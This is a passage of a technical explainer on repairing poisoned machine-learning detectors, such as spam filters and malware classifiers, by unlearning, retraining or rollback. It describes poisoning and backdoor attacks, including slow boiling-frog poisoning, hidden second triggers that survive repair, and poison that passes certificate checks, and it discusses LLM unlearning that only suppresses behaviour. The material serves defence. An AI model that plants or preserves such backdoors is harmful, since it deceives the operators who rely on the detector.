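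Suppose a dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, and the operator responds by moving the spam threshold from 0.9 to 0.99. Subtracting the attack emails later restores the model exactly and returns every score to its old value, but it leaves the threshold at 0.99. If 95% of spam scores above 0.9 but only 70% scores above 0.99, the detection rate will be 70% until the operator moves the threshold back.

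In PJScan, the threshold is the radius of the sphere around malicious files, and Cao and Yang's repair updates it along with the centre. Suppose the original radius is 1, and poisoning moves the centre by 0.5 and enlarges the radius to 1.6. If a repair moved only the centre back, the sphere would cover its original region plus a margin 0.6 wide. PJScan would catch at least as much malware as before the poisoning, but it would also flag harmless files in the margin.

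To set a new threshold, the operator needs benign samples that were not in the training set and that the attacker could not have supplied. A small set gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If a threshold flags 8 of 800 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. The operator should then measure both error rates on a separate set of samples, because the threshold was chosen to fit the first set.

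### When the old detection rate is the wrong target

Spam and malware change, so a detection rate from before the attack may no longer be achievable. The following invented figures show how an operator can separate this effect from the damage done by poisoning:

| Detector | Detection of January's malware | Detection of June's malware |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in January, before the attack | 95% | 88% |
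| Poisoned, in June | 80% | 70% |
| Repaired, in June | 94% | 91% |

The repaired detector catches 91% of June's malware, while January's detector would catch only 88%, so the repaired one is better than restoring the old model. The 95% measured in January is not a fair benchmark because it reflects January's malware. Comparing the repaired detector with a retrained reference would show whether the operator could do better than 91%.

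A 94% detection rate on January's malware is weak evidence of how well the detector catches current malware. The old test set is still useful for checking that the repair has not made the detector worse on samples it used to classify correctly.

According to *AI Data Security* (2025), gradual changes are more likely to be ordinary drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be poisoning by an attacker. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

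This rule would have worked for the sudden damage to the Facebook filter, but it would fail against boiling frog attacks and miss a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

### Must unlearning match retraining?

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has to match retraining or only has to remove the unwanted behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for the stricter meaning. Their paper concerns large language models, for which developers often use "unlearning" to mean making a model refuse certain questions or lose certain knowledge. They want to reserve the term for methods that meet this condition:

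distance(models from unlearning, models from retraining without the deletion set) ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is 0 for exact unlearning. The distance can be between the models' parameters or their outputs, but the reference is always the retrained model. By this standard, gradient ascent counts as unlearning only if it produces a model close to the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression, because it makes certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the training data's influence is gone.

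They accept that controlling outputs is valuable and often sufficient. They object that researchers claim to have removed data after testing only the model's behaviour. A model can stop giving a particular answer and still have the ability it gained from the deleted data. Poisoning is one of their main examples because it is meant to change how the model treats new inputs, which doesn't require the model to memorise the poisoned samples.

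A security operator has good reason to care more about behaviour. A rule that flags every file with a known trigger would stop the attack immediately, even though it leaves the backdoor in the model. Du and colleagues also prioritised behaviour when they corrected anomaly detectors.

But a behavioural test covers only the behaviour someone thought to test. If an attacker planted two triggers and the operator knows of one, removing the model's response to that trigger leaves the other in place. If the deletion set includes all the poison, making the model match one retrained without that set would remove both triggers. Behavioural tests protect against mistakes in the deletion set, so an operator needs both checks.

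Yoon and colleagues recommend both kinds of test. For poisoning, they want researchers to measure how often the trigger works or how often the model makes the targeted mistake. They also suggest trying to revive the supposedly forgotten behaviour, for example by training the model a little more on harmless data. This test is especially relevant to regularly updated detectors, since a suppressed backdoor might return with the next update.

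Where full retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute reference if researchers explain its limits. One option is the best copy of the model saved before the data entered training. For a detector, this copy shows how a model without the poison responds to the trigger. But it has also missed all the clean data that arrived later, so some disagreement with the repaired detector is normal.

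Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, survey ways to verify unlearning and divide them into behavioural and parametric methods. Behavioural methods examine the model's responses to chosen inputs. Parametric methods compare its parameters with those of a reference, or rely on a mathematical guarantee or a reproducible training record. The researchers consider parametric methods generally more reliable, but these methods often need access to the model's internals or training process. They also cite work in which a model passed one verification test and failed another.

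Most of these methods address privacy, where a person asks a company to delete data and wants proof. They need care when the deleted data is poison:

- Some tests treat worse performance on the deleted samples as a sign of success. This is misleading for clean-label poison, which a good malware classifier should still label benign.
- Relearning tests measure how many passes over the deleted data the model needs to fit it again. A slow relearner has supposedly forgotten more, but a damaged model may also learn slowly.
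- In backdoor tests, users plant a secret trigger in their own data before training, then check whether the model still responds to it after deletion. A poisoned detector already has the attacker's trigger, so the operator can use that one if the search has revealed it.

Xue and colleagues also describe DuplexGuard, in which deleting the requested data activates a hidden backdoor, proving that the deletion took place. Camouflaged poisoning attacks use the same effect, so this kind of proof is a poor choice for a security detector.

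### What each remedy needs

Rollback restores a copy of the detector saved before the poisoning began. The operator has to know when that was but, unlike with unlearning and retraining, does not need a list of the poisoned samples.

| | Unlearning | Retraining | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | List of poisoned samples, plus stored sums and the samples' content for exact subtraction | List of poisoned samples and the remaining training data | Saved copy and the date contamination began |
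| Time | Seconds to hours, often growing with the amount of poison | Full training time | Time to load the copy |
| What the detector loses | Clean samples deleted by mistake | Clean samples deleted by mistake | Everything it has learned since the copy |
| Remaining risk | Missed poison, or damage from an approximate method | Missed poison | Poison older than the copy, or new threats the copy cannot detect |

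Cao and Yang's attack on Zozzle shows why time matters. It cut detection from 93.1% to 37.8%, so if 1,000 malicious scripts arrived every hour, the poisoned detector would miss 553 more of them than the clean one. Suppose the operator also has an old copy that catches 88.1%, five points below the clean rate. The table uses the earlier estimate of 3.8 hours to unlearn all the poison:

| Response | Extra scripts missed per hour | Duration | Total |
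|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the poisoned detector running while retraining | 553 | 26 hours | about 14,400 |
| Leave it running while unlearning | 553 | 3.8 hours | about 2,100 |
| Roll back while retraining | 50 | 26 hours | 1,300 |

Rolling back and then retraining does the least harm here, even though unlearning is faster. The old copy would have to stay in use for about 42 hours before it missed as many scripts as unlearning did. The advantage is larger in practice, because the times for retraining and unlearning do not include the search for poisoned samples, and rollback can begin before that search is finished.

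The operator should store the feature set and threshold with every saved copy of the model, since restoring only the model could leave it with the poisoned detector's settings. The operator also has to remove the poison from the training archive before the next retraining.

When poisoning is slow, it is hard to tell when it began. An operator who suspects that a boiling frog attack lasted several months may have to restore a very old copy of the model and accept a large loss of detection. One compromise is to restore the old copy and train it on newer data that someone has checked.

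### All three remedies in one spam filter

SpamAssassin's learning component offers all three remedies. According to the manual page for its training tool, *sa-learn*, one option makes the filter forget specified messages, and another erases everything it has learned so that the operator can retrain it. Two more options back up the database and restore it.

The database stores how often each word or other token has occurred in spam and ham. A separate file records whether the filter learned each message as spam or ham, so that it can reverse the training. These counts are the stored sums that exact unlearning needs, but the operator must still supply the messages to forget.

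This can be a problem because SpamAssassin learns automatically from incoming mail by default. An operator who relied on automatic learning and did not keep the mail cannot make the filter forget the poisoned messages or retrain it, and can only restore an old copy or start again.

Forgetting may also be incomplete in a large database. When the number of tokens exceeds both 100,000 and a configured limit, SpamAssassin deletes the least recently seen ones. A dictionary attack adds many new tokens, so it could cause SpamAssassin to delete rare words learned from legitimate mail. Forgetting the attack emails would not restore the deleted words' counts.

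Retraining such a filter takes little computing power but requires sorted mail. The manual recommends at least 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages and reports little improvement beyond about 5,000. For initial training, it tells users to check every message by hand. The administrator's time is the scarce resource, which may explain why people prefer not to start again.

In *Spamassassin bayes and sa-learn*, a thread on the support forum for the web-hosting control panel InterWorx, an administrator suspected that attackers had poisoned the filter's database and hoped to avoid clearing it. The post gives no detection rates, and neither does Bursztein's account of the attempts on Gmail.

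### Official guidance

The NSA guidance focuses on keeping poisoned data out of training sets. It recommends cleaning the data before every training run and testing the model each time it takes in new data or user feedback. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance.

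One recommendation in the guidance is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. The guidance limits this to cases with few poisoned samples and says it works only during training, so it cannot help a model that is already trained. An operator can still train such a model further on clean data, but this had mixed results in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments.

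The most useful recommendation for recovery is to keep a signed record of where all the data came from and how it has changed. Operators can add to this record but cannot secretly alter earlier entries. If an attack comes to light, the record helps them list everything a suspicious source contributed so that the model can unlearn it, identify the data that remains for retraining, and find when the source's first sample arrived so that they can roll the model back to an earlier date.

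Under the guidance, operators should also check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database. This check detects tampering with stored data, but it misses samples that were poisoned before they arrived, such as a poisoned email sent to a spam trap or a harmless program with a hidden trigger. The operator signs these like any other sample, so they pass later certificate checks.
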